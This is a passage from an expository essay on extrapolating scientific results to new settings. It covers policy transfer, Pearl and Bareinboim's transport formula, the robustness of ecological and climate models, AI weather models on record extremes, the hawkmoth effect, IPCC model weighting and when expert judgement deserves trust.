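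Baetu (2016), in *The 'Big Picture'*, raises two other problems from basic research. First, early in an investigation, biologists use animals and cultured cells to discover a mechanism, so they do not yet have one to compare. Second, the mechanism that ends up in a textbook is a composite. Biologists may have found one step in yeast, another in mice and a third in cultured human cells, so perhaps nobody has traced the whole mechanism in a single species. Steel's method starts from a mechanism that researchers have traced in the animal, but assembling that mechanism already required several extrapolations.

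Baetu's objections only slightly weaken the aflatoxin case, because toxicologists knew a lot about the mechanism by the time they had to judge the risk to people. The objections are more serious for Steel's method as a general account of extrapolation. A defender can reply that later experiments test the composite mechanism, since researchers who rely on a wrong step will eventually get a result that makes no sense. That is a reason to trust old and heavily used mechanisms more than new ones.

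Khosrowi's objection matters most to governments. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison, and the question was whether it had caused cancers that doctors could already see. A government considering a new program wants to predict its effect before it begins.

His example is a program that gives away insecticide-treated bed nets, which has reduced malaria in one place. It will work elsewhere only if people hang the nets over their beds, and some might use them for fishing. In a place where nobody has ever had a net, there are no statistics about what people do with them. Handing out nets there to find out would run into the same circle, because the trial would answer the question directly and make extrapolation unnecessary.

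He suggests gathering other kinds of evidence by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a free net. The answers may be unreliable, but they can reveal that a whole village intends to fish with the nets. Interviews alone would not show how many cases of malaria the nets would prevent, so the first experiment would still be needed.

### Support factors

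Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy* uses the term *support factors* for the other conditions that a cause needs to have its effect. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen around, and bed nets work only if people hang them.

In the late 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned young children to classes of about 15 or about 23, and the children in small classes learned more. In 1996 California began reducing class sizes in the early grades across the state. Schools suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms, so they hired many people without full qualifications and took over rooms meant for other uses. Tennessee's experiment had been small enough that schools could find good teachers and space. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin estimated in 2009 that smaller classes helped in California, but that the new teachers'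 inexperience reduced the benefit.

An equation of the kind Khosrowi uses shows how a support factor works:

$$Y = c + bX + gWX$$

Suppose that reducing a class by one child raises test scores by $b + gW$, where $W$ is teaching quality and $b$ and $g$ are constants. If $b$ is zero, smaller classes do nothing without good teachers. An experiment gives only the average of $b + gW$ across the participating schools, so a state with worse teachers should expect a smaller gain, even if $b$ and $g$ are the same there.

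The constants may also differ between places. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils review what they learned in class. In another place, children who take the lessons might be teased for needing them and lose confidence. The constant $g$ would then be positive in the first place and negative in the second, and measuring how many children take extra lessons would not reveal the difference.

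Cartwright's approach is more practical than asking whether two places are similar. Tennessee and California differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with how children learn. Asking what small classes need to work narrows the search to a few things that an official can check. The weakness is that an experiment does not identify its support factors, so people have to think of a factor before they can look for it. If every school in the experiment had enough classrooms, the results would look the same whether or not classrooms mattered.

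### The transport formula

Once people know which factor matters and how common it is in the new place, they can calculate what to expect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers are entitled to carry the result of an experiment over to a new population. Their simplest answer is this *transport formula*:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

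Here $y$ is an outcome such as recovery, $x$ is a treatment and $z$ is a person's age group. The notation $do(x)$ means that somebody assigns the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of observing who chooses it. $P$ stands for probabilities in the experiment and $P^*$ for probabilities in the new population. The formula multiplies the experimental result for each age group by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the products. The benefit of a treatment is the total with the treatment minus the total without it.

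Suppose a treatment helps 20 in 100 young patients and 5 in 100 old ones.

| | Young | Old | Patients helped, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 |
| New population | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 |

A hospital that relied on the trial's headline figure would expect more than twice the benefit that its patients will get.

The calculation assumes that the treatment helps people of the same age equally in both places. If the old patients in the new population are frailer, and the treatment helps only 2 in 100 of them, the answer is 5.6 instead of 8. Neither the trial nor a count of people's ages would show this. Economists would say that the effect at each age has to be an invariant relation.

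Sampling error is a more ordinary problem. Suppose the trial had 1,000 patients, half of them received the treatment, and 30 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their age. The figure of 17 is then uncertain by about 6 in either direction, and the figure of 8 by about 10, because the second figure depends mostly on the old patients and the trial had only 200 of them. If the trial had included no old patients, there would be no figure for them to put into the formula. The formula can adjust for a different mixture of the groups in the trial, but it cannot supply results for a group the trial left out.

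### Choosing the wrong factor

Pearl and Bareinboim show that adjusting for a difference between two populations can make an estimate worse. A trial might test every patient's language skills but not record their ages. In the city that ran the trial, all the old patients speak the language well and none of the young ones do. The treatment therefore helps 5 in 100 good speakers and 20 in 100 poor ones, even though language skill doesn't affect how well it works.

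In another city, 60 percent of patients speak the language well. If the treatment helps 5 in 100 good speakers and 20 in 100 others, as in the trial, it should help 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 in 100 patients there. This is correct if 60 percent of the patients are old, because the benefit depends on age. But the city might have the same ages as the first, and its schools might have taught half the young people to speak well. Then 20 percent of all patients are old and speak well, another 40 percent are young and speak well, and the treatment helps 17 in 100, as it did in the trial.

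The trial results and the language scores are the same in both cases. Choosing between 11 and 17 requires knowing why the second city has more good speakers. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over depends on causes and cannot be determined from the statistics alone.

To judge whether a result from one population applies to another, researchers can draw a diagram of the causes at work and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two. By leaving a mechanism unmarked, they claim that it is the same in both. Mathematical rules then determine whether the result can carry over and which data the researchers would need. If they mark every mechanism, no result can carry over.

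The rules do not tell researchers where to put the marks, so a critic can fairly say that the hard part is still to be done. Khosrowi doubts that researchers can usually check that a mechanism is the same in both places without falling into the circle. Still, a diagram shows everyone what a researcher has assumed. Pearl and Bareinboim call assumptions "self-destructive in their honesty" because clearer ones attract more criticism, and they think this is why scientists prefer to list vague threats to their conclusions.

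### Tests of transfer

Researchers can also study extrapolation by experiment. They hide some of their data, fit a model to the rest, and check how well it predicts conditions absent from the data used to fit it. Ecologists have done this with *species-distribution models*, which relate records of where a species lives to the local climate. People use these models to forecast where the species could live in a warmer world.

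In 2006 Christophe Randin and colleagues fitted models of where 54 mountain plant species grow in Switzerland and Austria, then used each country's models to predict where the plants grew in the other. The models failed to transfer for more than half the species in both directions. A flexible type of model fitted the data from its own country 24 percent better than a simpler type, but lost more accuracy in the other country.

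Seth Wenger and Julian Olden found much the same with two species of trout in the western United States in 2012. Very flexible models, random forests and neural networks, made excellent predictions for data like those they had learned from, but transferred poorly to new conditions unless the researchers limited their complexity. Simpler models transferred better. This is probably because competitors and past land use, as well as climate, affect where a plant or fish lives, and a flexible model can fit their local effects as if they were effects of climate.

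*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many machine-learning models for image recognition on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The models that did better on familiar data usually did better on unfamiliar data too, whatever their design, training set size or length of training.

Comparing models on one test set can show which model to choose, but not how accurate it will be on new data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new set of test photographs, following the recipe of the ImageNet collection as closely as they could. Image-recognition models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed.

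Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, with a weaker relation for some artificially distorted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which the models that scored best on data like their training data scored worst on other data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they compared. Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed in 2025 that errors in the training labels, together with many irrelevant features, can also reverse the relation, and that larger datasets may not help.

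Improving a model's score where it was developed can make it worse elsewhere. Suppose a cancer detector that looks only at the shape of cells is right 85 percent of the time at any hospital. At the hospital where it was developed, the color of the stain also happens to be associated with cancer, so a detector that uses both shape and color is right 95 percent of the time there but 60 percent elsewhere. If developers keep raising the score at their own hospital by relying more on color, each improvement makes the detector worse at other hospitals. Before using scores from one hospital to predict scores at others, someone needs to know whether the better detectors improved by using signs that also indicate cancer at the other hospitals.

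### Weather models that never saw a great storm

A controlled experiment on AI weather models separates these possibilities more clearly. These models learn from past weather records how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours, without using the equations of physics. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained one such model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained some versions on data without the strongest tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5). They then tested all versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the top of the scale.

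| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere (also a quarter) | Storms barely grew stronger than any in the training data |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean region | Much better in that region than with none anywhere, though worse than with complete data |

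The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that Hurricane Lee, which reached Category 5 in 2023, would first weaken and then remain a moderate storm. When started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken too. Yet its forecasts of ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths were about as good as the full version's, so someone who checked only those would not have noticed anything wrong.

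The center of a strong storm has very low air pressure, and the reduced training data still contained plenty of pressures that low, in winter storms outside the tropics. These didn't help the model predict strong tropical cyclones, because winter storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from warm, moist air over the ocean. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The model could apply what it had learned in a new place where the same causes were at work, but not to a different kind of storm with a similar pressure.

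Sun and colleagues tested only one fairly old model, because training 25 copies was expensive. They expected other AI weather models to have the same limitation, since those models learn in much the same way.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several AI models on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The leading European physics-based model forecast these extremes better almost everywhere, although most of the AI models were better on average weather. The AI models' errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural difficulty extrapolating beyond their training data.

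But errors can also grow this way when a model gives a single number, the average of the likely outcomes, as the AI models in the study were trained to do. Suppose that on certain days the temperature follows a bell curve around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that a perfect forecaster, asked for the average, says 38. If the record is 40, the temperature will break it on 16 percent of those days and average 41.1 when it does. On days above 42, it will average 42.7. Judged only on these days, the perfect forecaster will be an average of 3.1 degrees too low on the record days and 4.7 too low on the days above 42.

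The physics-based model gives one possible course of events instead of an average, so it can predict extremes more often. Because selecting days by their outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on days when the forecast broke the record, and the physics-based model still did better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted all the models in the same way before scoring them and found that the AI models were more informative about extremes in most settings.

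A fairer comparison uses *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. Zhang and colleagues expected that AI ensembles would probably have similar trouble, because they learn from the same data. In October 2026 two studies tested this on the weather of 2022. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the best AI ensemble. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the overall result.

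Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that AI ensembles forecast record heat and cold better than the physics-based ensemble, with mixed results for wind. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better at the old record and 55 to 62 percent better far beyond it. Much of that gain came from fewer false alarms, and the most extreme group had only 28 cases, some perhaps from the same heat wave.

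These studies do not overturn Sun and colleagues' finding about cyclones. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on the whole world may have seen similar weather. But Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones everywhere in their test, and nobody has reported the same test for the new ensembles.

Cyclones also remain difficult to forecast in practice. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI ensemble located about 90 percent of the storms they compared in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but still underestimated the strongest winds. A storm's path depends mostly on large air currents, which are common in the training data, while its peak winds depend on the rare conditions near its center. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system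 trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data, whose strength forecasts beat those of specialized physics-based models. This suggests that many of the earlier errors came from gaps in the training data.

### Mechanistic and fitted models

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of weather model to how they work. A *mechanistic* model represents the causes of what it predicts, here with equations for the movement of air and heat, while a purely fitted model reproduces patterns in data. The equations of motion don't change when temperatures pass the record high, so there is no obvious reason for a mechanistic weather model to fail there.

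The advantage of a mechanistic model may be that people can test its parts separately, often over a much wider range than the whole. A weather model, for example, can contain the relation between temperature and the most water vapor that air can hold. A straight line fitted to this relation between 10 and 20°C would be more than a quarter too low at 35°C. A model that contains the real relation will get it right even on a day hotter than any in the model's record, because physicists have measured the relation in laboratories at far higher temperatures, although the model as a whole has not been tested in such heat.

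A fitted model can learn the same curve if its data include hotter places. This is probably one reason AI ensembles perform well on local heat records. Mechanistic models should therefore have the greatest advantage when conditions are new everywhere, as on a much warmer planet.

Mechanistic models have fitted parts too. Global weather models divide the air into blocks larger than most clouds, so modelers represent clouds with simplified formulas and adjust the constants to match observations. Crater had a sensible physical form, but its constants came from tests on small pieces of foam. If a prediction depends mainly on the fitted part, the well-tested laws elsewhere in the model do little to make it reliable.

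Fitting can help a lot when there is plenty of data. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, using its past errors. The share of heat records above every forecast fell from 39 to 45 percent to between 9 and 16 percent, about as low as for the best AI ensemble, but the correction also made records seem more likely than they were. It was possible only because weather forecasters have thousands of past forecasts to learn from. Nobody has past errors from which to correct a forecast for the climate of 2100, so such a forecast has to depend much more on the physics.

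## Agreement among models and expert judgement in place of tests

Climate scientists cannot check a forecast for 2100, but they can compare it with forecasts from other models. Research centers around the world run a few dozen climate models, which simplify clouds, oceans and ice in somewhat different ways. If nearly all of them project that a region will get drier, their agreement suggests that the result does not depend on any one model's simplifications. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who defends this kind of reasoning, cites a survey by Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), who found 118 articles relying on it in six leading climate journals. They also warned that the weight of agreement depends on how independent the models are, which modelers had not assessed.

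### Independent lies

The biologist Richard Levins (1966) made the classic version of the argument in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. A faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred equations, and some of the constants would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption and simplify everything else differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result that all the models give a *robust theorem*.

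One of his robust theorems is that species in unpredictable surroundings evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two kinds of habitat, another with a continuous range of habitats, and a third that included simple genetics.

Levins's example of a fragile result is the claim that populations that can grow faster are smaller on average. He could derive it from the standard equation for population growth, but adding deaths from an outside predator can reverse it. If $r$ is the growth rate, $K$ the largest population the surroundings can support and $p$ the rate of these extra deaths, the population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$.

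### Orzack and Sober's objection

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence about nature. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) sets out their argument as three cases. If modelers know that at least one of the models is true, then anything all the models imply is true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the agreement proves nothing, because a false assumption the models share may have produced it. For example, several economic models without a financial sector could all predict that no banking collapse is coming. Levins wanted the method for models he knew to be false, so the first case does not apply to his method.

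Weisberg replies with an example about predators and their prey. In the simplest model, $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP$$

$r$ is the prey's growth rate, $m$ the predators' death rate, $a$ the rate at which predators catch prey, and $b$ the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. The average number of predators is $P = r/a$, and the average number of prey is $V = m/(ab)$. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so predators become rarer and prey more common.

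The simplest model also implies that the two populations rise and fall forever. That result disappears if the modeler adds a limit to how many prey the land can feed, but the effect of the pesticide remains. In the table, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, the limit is 200 prey, and the pesticide lowers $r$ from 1 to 0.8 and raises $m$ from 0.5 to 0.7:

| Model | Prey, before and after | Predators, before and after |
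|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 50 → 70 | 10 → 8 |
| With a limit on prey | 50 → 70 | 7.5 → 5.2 |

Weisberg reports the same effect in a third model, in which each predator can eat only so much. He concludes that the robust theorem is conditional. Other things being equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey if the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey breed and the number of prey depends mostly on how fast the predators die. Agreement among the models helps identify this condition but doesn't show that any particular field meets it. A farmer would also need evidence that the insects there interact in this way and that nothing else interferes.

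This answers the charge that Levins was trying to learn about nature without observing it. But most of Orzack and Sober's objection still holds, because agreement among the models does not by itself make the prediction likely for a real field.

### Bathroom scales

Many people still feel that agreement among models would be too great a coincidence if the result were false. Margherita Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why this is sometimes right. If someone steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and they all read 300 pounds, that person probably weighs 300 pounds. The scales could all be faulty, but there is no reason for them to be faulty in the same way, and a real weight of 300 pounds would explain their agreement.

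A person's weight causes the reading on a scale, but a warmer 2100 does not cause today's models to project warming. Harris therefore argues that the truth of a result does not by itself explain why models with different false assumptions all give it. There must also be an explanation of why these models would get this kind of question right.

In 2025 Orzack and Sober, with the philosopher Brian McLoone, added that what a model implies is a matter of mathematics, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from seeing it worked out. Aki Lehtinen answers in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modelers are not perfect reasoners. When they find that they can drop an assumption and still get the result, they have reason to be more confident that the result comes from the parts that remain. Lehtinen accepts that this alone is not evidence about the world. It becomes relevant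 if a tested prediction and one that can't be tested depend on the same parts of the model.

Climate models have some support of this kind, because the physics that produces their projected warming also reproduces much of the warming so far. The support is weaker for projections of rainfall in a particular valley, which may depend on parts of the model that past warming hardly tests.

### Climate models as voters

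In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker asked whether agreement among climate models made a hypothesis about the future likely to be true, or should greatly increase scientists' confidence in it. She called her findings "disappointing" because the conditions that would justify either conclusion did not clearly hold. Corey Dethier describes this view as the apparent consensus among philosophers, but he disagrees with it. He thinks it is reasonable to presume climate models are reliable on yes-or-no questions unless there is specific evidence otherwise, since they are based on accepted physics and their makers examine them closely.

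Wendy Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, returned to the problem by treating models as voters. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the 18th century says that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority. But if each is more likely to be wrong, a larger group does worse:

| Chance that each model is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 31 is right |
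|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 87% |
| 40% | 25% | 13% |

Climate models are not fully independent, because some are variants of one another and many share methods. Researchers have estimated that a few dozen models may be equivalent to only about a dozen independent ones. Models may also be less reliable than chance on some questions. Suppose that summer rainfall in a region will fall by 2 percent, but most models represent some process badly, which makes their projected change 4 percentage points too high. Most will project an increase, and adding more models of the same kind will make the wrong answer look better supported.

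Parker's new idea is that the pattern of agreement among models can be evidence of how reliable they are. Suppose that a dozen independent models answer many questions of the same type, and at least eleven of them agree almost every time. Such agreement would occur on fewer than one question in 100 if each model were right half the time, but on about 88 in 100 if each were right 95 percent of the time. Regular near-unanimity is therefore strong evidence against middling reliability.

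But models that were wrong 95 percent of the time would agree just as often. Scientists need other evidence to rule this out, such as a good understanding of the process involved. Parker acknowledges that strong agreement so far has mostly been on questions scientists could already answer, such as whether most places will get warmer. Her method might be most useful for intermediate questions, where scientists trust the physics but don't know how accurately the models calculate its effects.

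### The hawkmoth effect

Agreement would be worth even less if a tiny error in a model's equations could ruin its forecasts. *Structural model error* is error in the form of the equations, which no choice of constants would correct. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that structural error is a worse problem than the "butterfly effect", in which tiny differences at the start of a forecast grow until they dominate it.

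Forecasters can allow for the butterfly effect by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and colleagues tested what happens to such a forecast when the equation is slightly wrong. They imagined a pond in which $x_t$ is the number of fish in week $t$, as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster believes that

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

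but the true equation is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\cdot 4x_t(1-x_t) + 0.32\,(x_t - 2x_t^3 + x_t^4)$$

The two equations never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. When Frigg and colleagues ran both from the same 1,024 starting points, the results overlapped fairly well after four weeks but had almost nothing in common after eight. The forecaster gave a high probability to numbers of fish that would not occur and a very low probability to the number that did.

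This happens because a small difference roughly doubles each week, on average. An error of 0.005 that doubles seven times becomes 0.64, more than half the possible range. Differences between starting points grow at the same rate, so the result also depends on how precisely the forecaster knows the starting number of fish. If that uncertainty were much larger than 0.005, the forecasts would spread over most of the range before the error in the equation could separate them.

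Erica Thompson named this the *hawkmoth effect* in 2013, after an insect that is better camouflaged than a butterfly. Frigg and colleagues claim that it threatens nonlinear models in general, where effects are not proportional to causes. In their view, even the slightest structural error compromises such a model's ability to give probabilities reliable enough to guide decisions. They argue that anyone who predicts with such a model must show that it is immune.

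### What the mathematics guarantees

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that small changes to a model's equations sometimes matter a great deal. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the leading European weather model predicted the landfall, while an American model predicted that the storm would head out to sea. But the paper denies that the mathematics Frigg and colleagues cite shows that small changes generally matter this much.

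That mathematics concerns *structural stability*. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every equation close enough to its own produces the same overall pattern of behavior, apart from some stretching. A system lacks this property if, however narrowly "close" is defined, even one close equation is an exception, and that exception's predictions may differ very little. The butterfly effect, as scientists usually understand it, is much stronger, because almost every nearby starting point leads to a very different outcome.

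A pendulum without friction would swing forever, but any friction eventually stops it, so the frictionless model is not structurally stable. But if friction takes 0.01 percent off each swing, the model still predicts the size of the hundredth swing to within about 1 percent. Nabergall and colleagues point out that the solar system is not structurally stable either, yet astronomers predict its motions very well.

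Nabergall and colleagues also point out that there is a natural way to count starting points but not equations, so it is unclear what it would mean for "most" nearby models to go wrong. Modelers report that small changes, such as adjusting a constant, usually make little difference to a simulated climate. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that scientists have to examine the evidence case by case.

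Their objection refutes the claim that a nonlinear model is useless until somebody proves otherwise. But the fish example shows that a model can be almost right each week and badly wrong after two months, so a nearly correct model can still forecast badly. Weather forecasters can measure how much this matters from thousands of past forecasts. Climate scientists have to judge it from the recorded past, from how the results change when they alter the equations, and from comparisons between models.

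### The IPCC's discount

For its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, fitted a bell curve to the models' projections of warming and took the middle 90 percent as its range. It judged the actual warming only "likely" to fall in that range, which in its vocabulary means a chance of at least 66 percent. For one moderately high path of emissions, the range was 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100.

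This discount matters a lot to anyone planning for bad outcomes. Without it, the bell curve gives a 5 percent chance of more than 3.1°C. If there is exactly a 66 percent chance of falling inside the range, and the rest is split evenly above and below it, the chance of more than 3.1°C rises to 17 percent. A bell curve matching those odds would have a 90 percent range of about 0.8 to 3.7°C.

Parker calls the approach pragmatic. It avoids treating the models as a random sample of the truth, which they are not, and gives planners more information than a bare list of possibilities would. She also notes that the IPCC could have chosen a different curve or a larger discount. Expert judgment, rather than the models' results, determined the size of the discount.

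### The models that warmed too fast

The next generation of models, finished around 2020, was better than the last by the usual measures. But several of the new models had a *climate sensitivity* (the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles) well above the 1.5 to 4.5°C that scientists had considered likely for decades. According to a 2022 article by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, ten of 55 models had a sensitivity above 5°C. Mark Zelinka and colleagues traced most of the increase in sensitivity to clouds, especially low clouds that thin as the air warms and let in more sunlight.

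Scientists had several reasons to doubt the fast-warming models. In 2020 a large review led by Steven Sherwood, which combined physical understanding, recorded warming and evidence from ancient climates, found a sensitivity above 4.5°C unlikely. Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues compared the models with recorded warming from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases were rising quickly and other influences on the climate were changing much less, and found that many high-sensitivity models had warmed too fast. When Jiang Zhu and colleagues used one of these models to simulate the last ice age, it produced a world more than 11°C colder than before industrialization, whereas chemical traces in sediments suggest it was about 6°C colder.

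For its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped weighting all models equally when projecting global temperature. It averaged three studies that had given less weight to models that reproduced recent warming poorly, and combined the result with a simpler model adjusted to observations. It was then willing to call the resulting range "very likely", meaning a chance of at least 90 percent. With high emissions, that range was 2.4 to 4.8°C of warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100.

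Parker thinks the fast-warming models were puzzling because people judged models by how closely they resembled the climate overall. A model can score well on average over rainfall, winds and sea ice and still respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. In her terms, the new tests checked whether the models were adequate for projecting global temperature. A model that failed them may still be good for studying storms.

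The down-weighting calls for some caution because scientists ran extra tests when the results surprised them, and surprising models tend to attract more scrutiny than ones that confirm expectations. But scientists compared every model with past warming in the same way, and a model with high sensitivity could have passed. The IPCC weighted models equally for most other quantities, including rainfall, because there was no accepted way to weight them differently.

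### The record warmth since 2023

According to the World Meteorological Organization, the world was about 1.45°C warmer in 2023 than in 1850–1900, 1.55°C warmer in 2024 and 1.44°C warmer in 2025. In 2024 Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, wrote that 2023 was about 0.2°C warmer than predicted and that scientists could not fully explain why. The warmth raised the possibility that the IPCC had been wrong to discount the fast-warming models.

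A few warm years cannot show which model has the right warming rate, because the temperature also varies by roughly 0.1°C from year to year for other reasons. If those variations are independent, the uncertainty in a measured trend is about ±0.22°C per decade over 10 years, but only about ±0.04°C per decade over 30 years. Ten years of data would therefore not reliably distinguish a model that warms by 0.2°C per decade from one that warms by 0.3°C.

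In 2025 Jens Terhaar and colleagues estimated that a jump in sea temperatures as large as the one in 2023 and 2024 would occur about once in 500 years at the current rate of warming. They found that climate models sometimes produce such jumps, so the 2023 and 2024 jump alone does not prove that the models lack something.

In an analysis posted in 2025 and published in 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf subtracted the estimated effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, from the temperature record. They found that the world had warmed by about 0.35°C per decade since about 2015, compared with just under 0.2°C per decade from 1970 to 2015. Subtracting these effects reduces short-term variation but does not show what caused the acceleration.

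The cause matters because aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from burning fuel, cool the planet and hide part of the warming. In a simple model, warming is $s(G - A)$, where $G$ is the heating from greenhouse gases and $A$ the cooling from aerosols, both in watts per square meter, and $s$ is how strongly the climate responds. If $G$ is 3.8, two quite different climates produce the same warming today:

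| Response ($s$) | Aerosol cooling ($A$) | Warming today | Warming if the air were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.1 | 1.3°C | 1.8°C |
| 0.65 | 1.8 | 1.3°C | 2.5°C |

James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that our climate is closer to the second kind, with a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, and attributed much of the recent acceleration in warming to cleaner fuel for ships. Most other estimates of the effect of shipping are much smaller. Bjørn Samset and colleagues (2025), using eight climate models, attributed about 0.07°C of warming to falling pollution in East Asia. Helge Goessling and colleagues (2025) found that the Earth reflected unusually little sunlight in 2023, mainly because it had fewer low clouds. If the warming itself reduced the clouds, the sensitivity may be high, but if cleaner air did, the record warmth is weaker evidence about sensitivity.

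The clearest new evidence concerns the models that warm slowly. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025) compared models with satellite measurements of how much more energy the Earth absorbs than it emits. This excess increased markedly between 2001 and 2023, and models with low climate sensitivity, especially below 2.5°C, failed to reproduce the increase. The recent data weaken the case for the slowest-warming models without restoring equal weight to the fast-warming ones.

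### When expert judgment deserves weight

Experts decided how much to discount the models' range, which tests were relevant and how far to trust them. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree, since Klein admired the quick decisions of fire commanders and Kahneman had spent decades documenting overconfident judgments. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the expert's surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

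Anesthesiologists usually find out within minutes whether they misjudged a dose, but radiologists may never learn whether a shadow they dismissed on a scan was a tumor. Kahneman and Klein therefore expected anesthesiologists to develop better intuitions. They also warned that experts without such feedback may feel just as confident as those who get it.

Long-range climate projection arguably meets the first condition in part, because the physics is regular even if a warmer world behaves in unfamiliar ways. It fails the second because a 40-year-old scientist who forecasts the climate of 2100 will probably never learn how accurate the forecast was.

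Kahneman and Klein also noticed that people can be expert in one part of their job and not in another. Climate modelers get quick feedback when they change how a model represents clouds and rerun it, so they may have excellent intuitions about what the model will do. But they are learning about the model, and they may mistake this for experience of the climate.

These conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also give reasons that others can check. Scientists doubted a climate sensitivity above 5°C because of evidence from ice ages, recorded warming and physics, and a critic can dispute each of these without relying on anyone's intuition. Expert judgement matters most where such evidence is lacking, as it is for the collapse of ice sheets.

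One substitute for feedback is to test the experts on questions whose answers are known. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100, and gave more weight to those who had done better on such questions. For 5°C of warming, the combined median estimate was 51 centimeters, with a 5 percent chance of more than 178. The test can expose experts who are habitually overconfident, but an expert who accurately estimates how much ice Greenland lost in the last decade may still not know whether part of Antarctica will collapse in the next century.

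## What a failed prediction shows about a model

When a prediction turns out to be wrong, the fault may not lie in the model. Jebeile and Barberousse (2016), in *Empirical agreement in model validation*, discuss the equation for the path of an artillery shell. It follows from Newton's second law if the shell is a point, the air is still and the Earth is flat. If a shell lands 200 meters from its target, gunners suspect the wind long before they doubt Newton's second law.

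The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906. A model $M$ gives a prediction $P$ only together with other assumptions, $A_1$ to $A_n$, about such things as starting conditions, instruments and outside influences:

$$(M \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

If $P$ is false, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Jebeile and Barberousse add that models also contain approximations and adjusted constants, so a modeler usually can't test each piece alone. They think the problem is smaller for some kinds of model. For example, a river model based on fluid mechanics uses a theory that people have tested in many other places.

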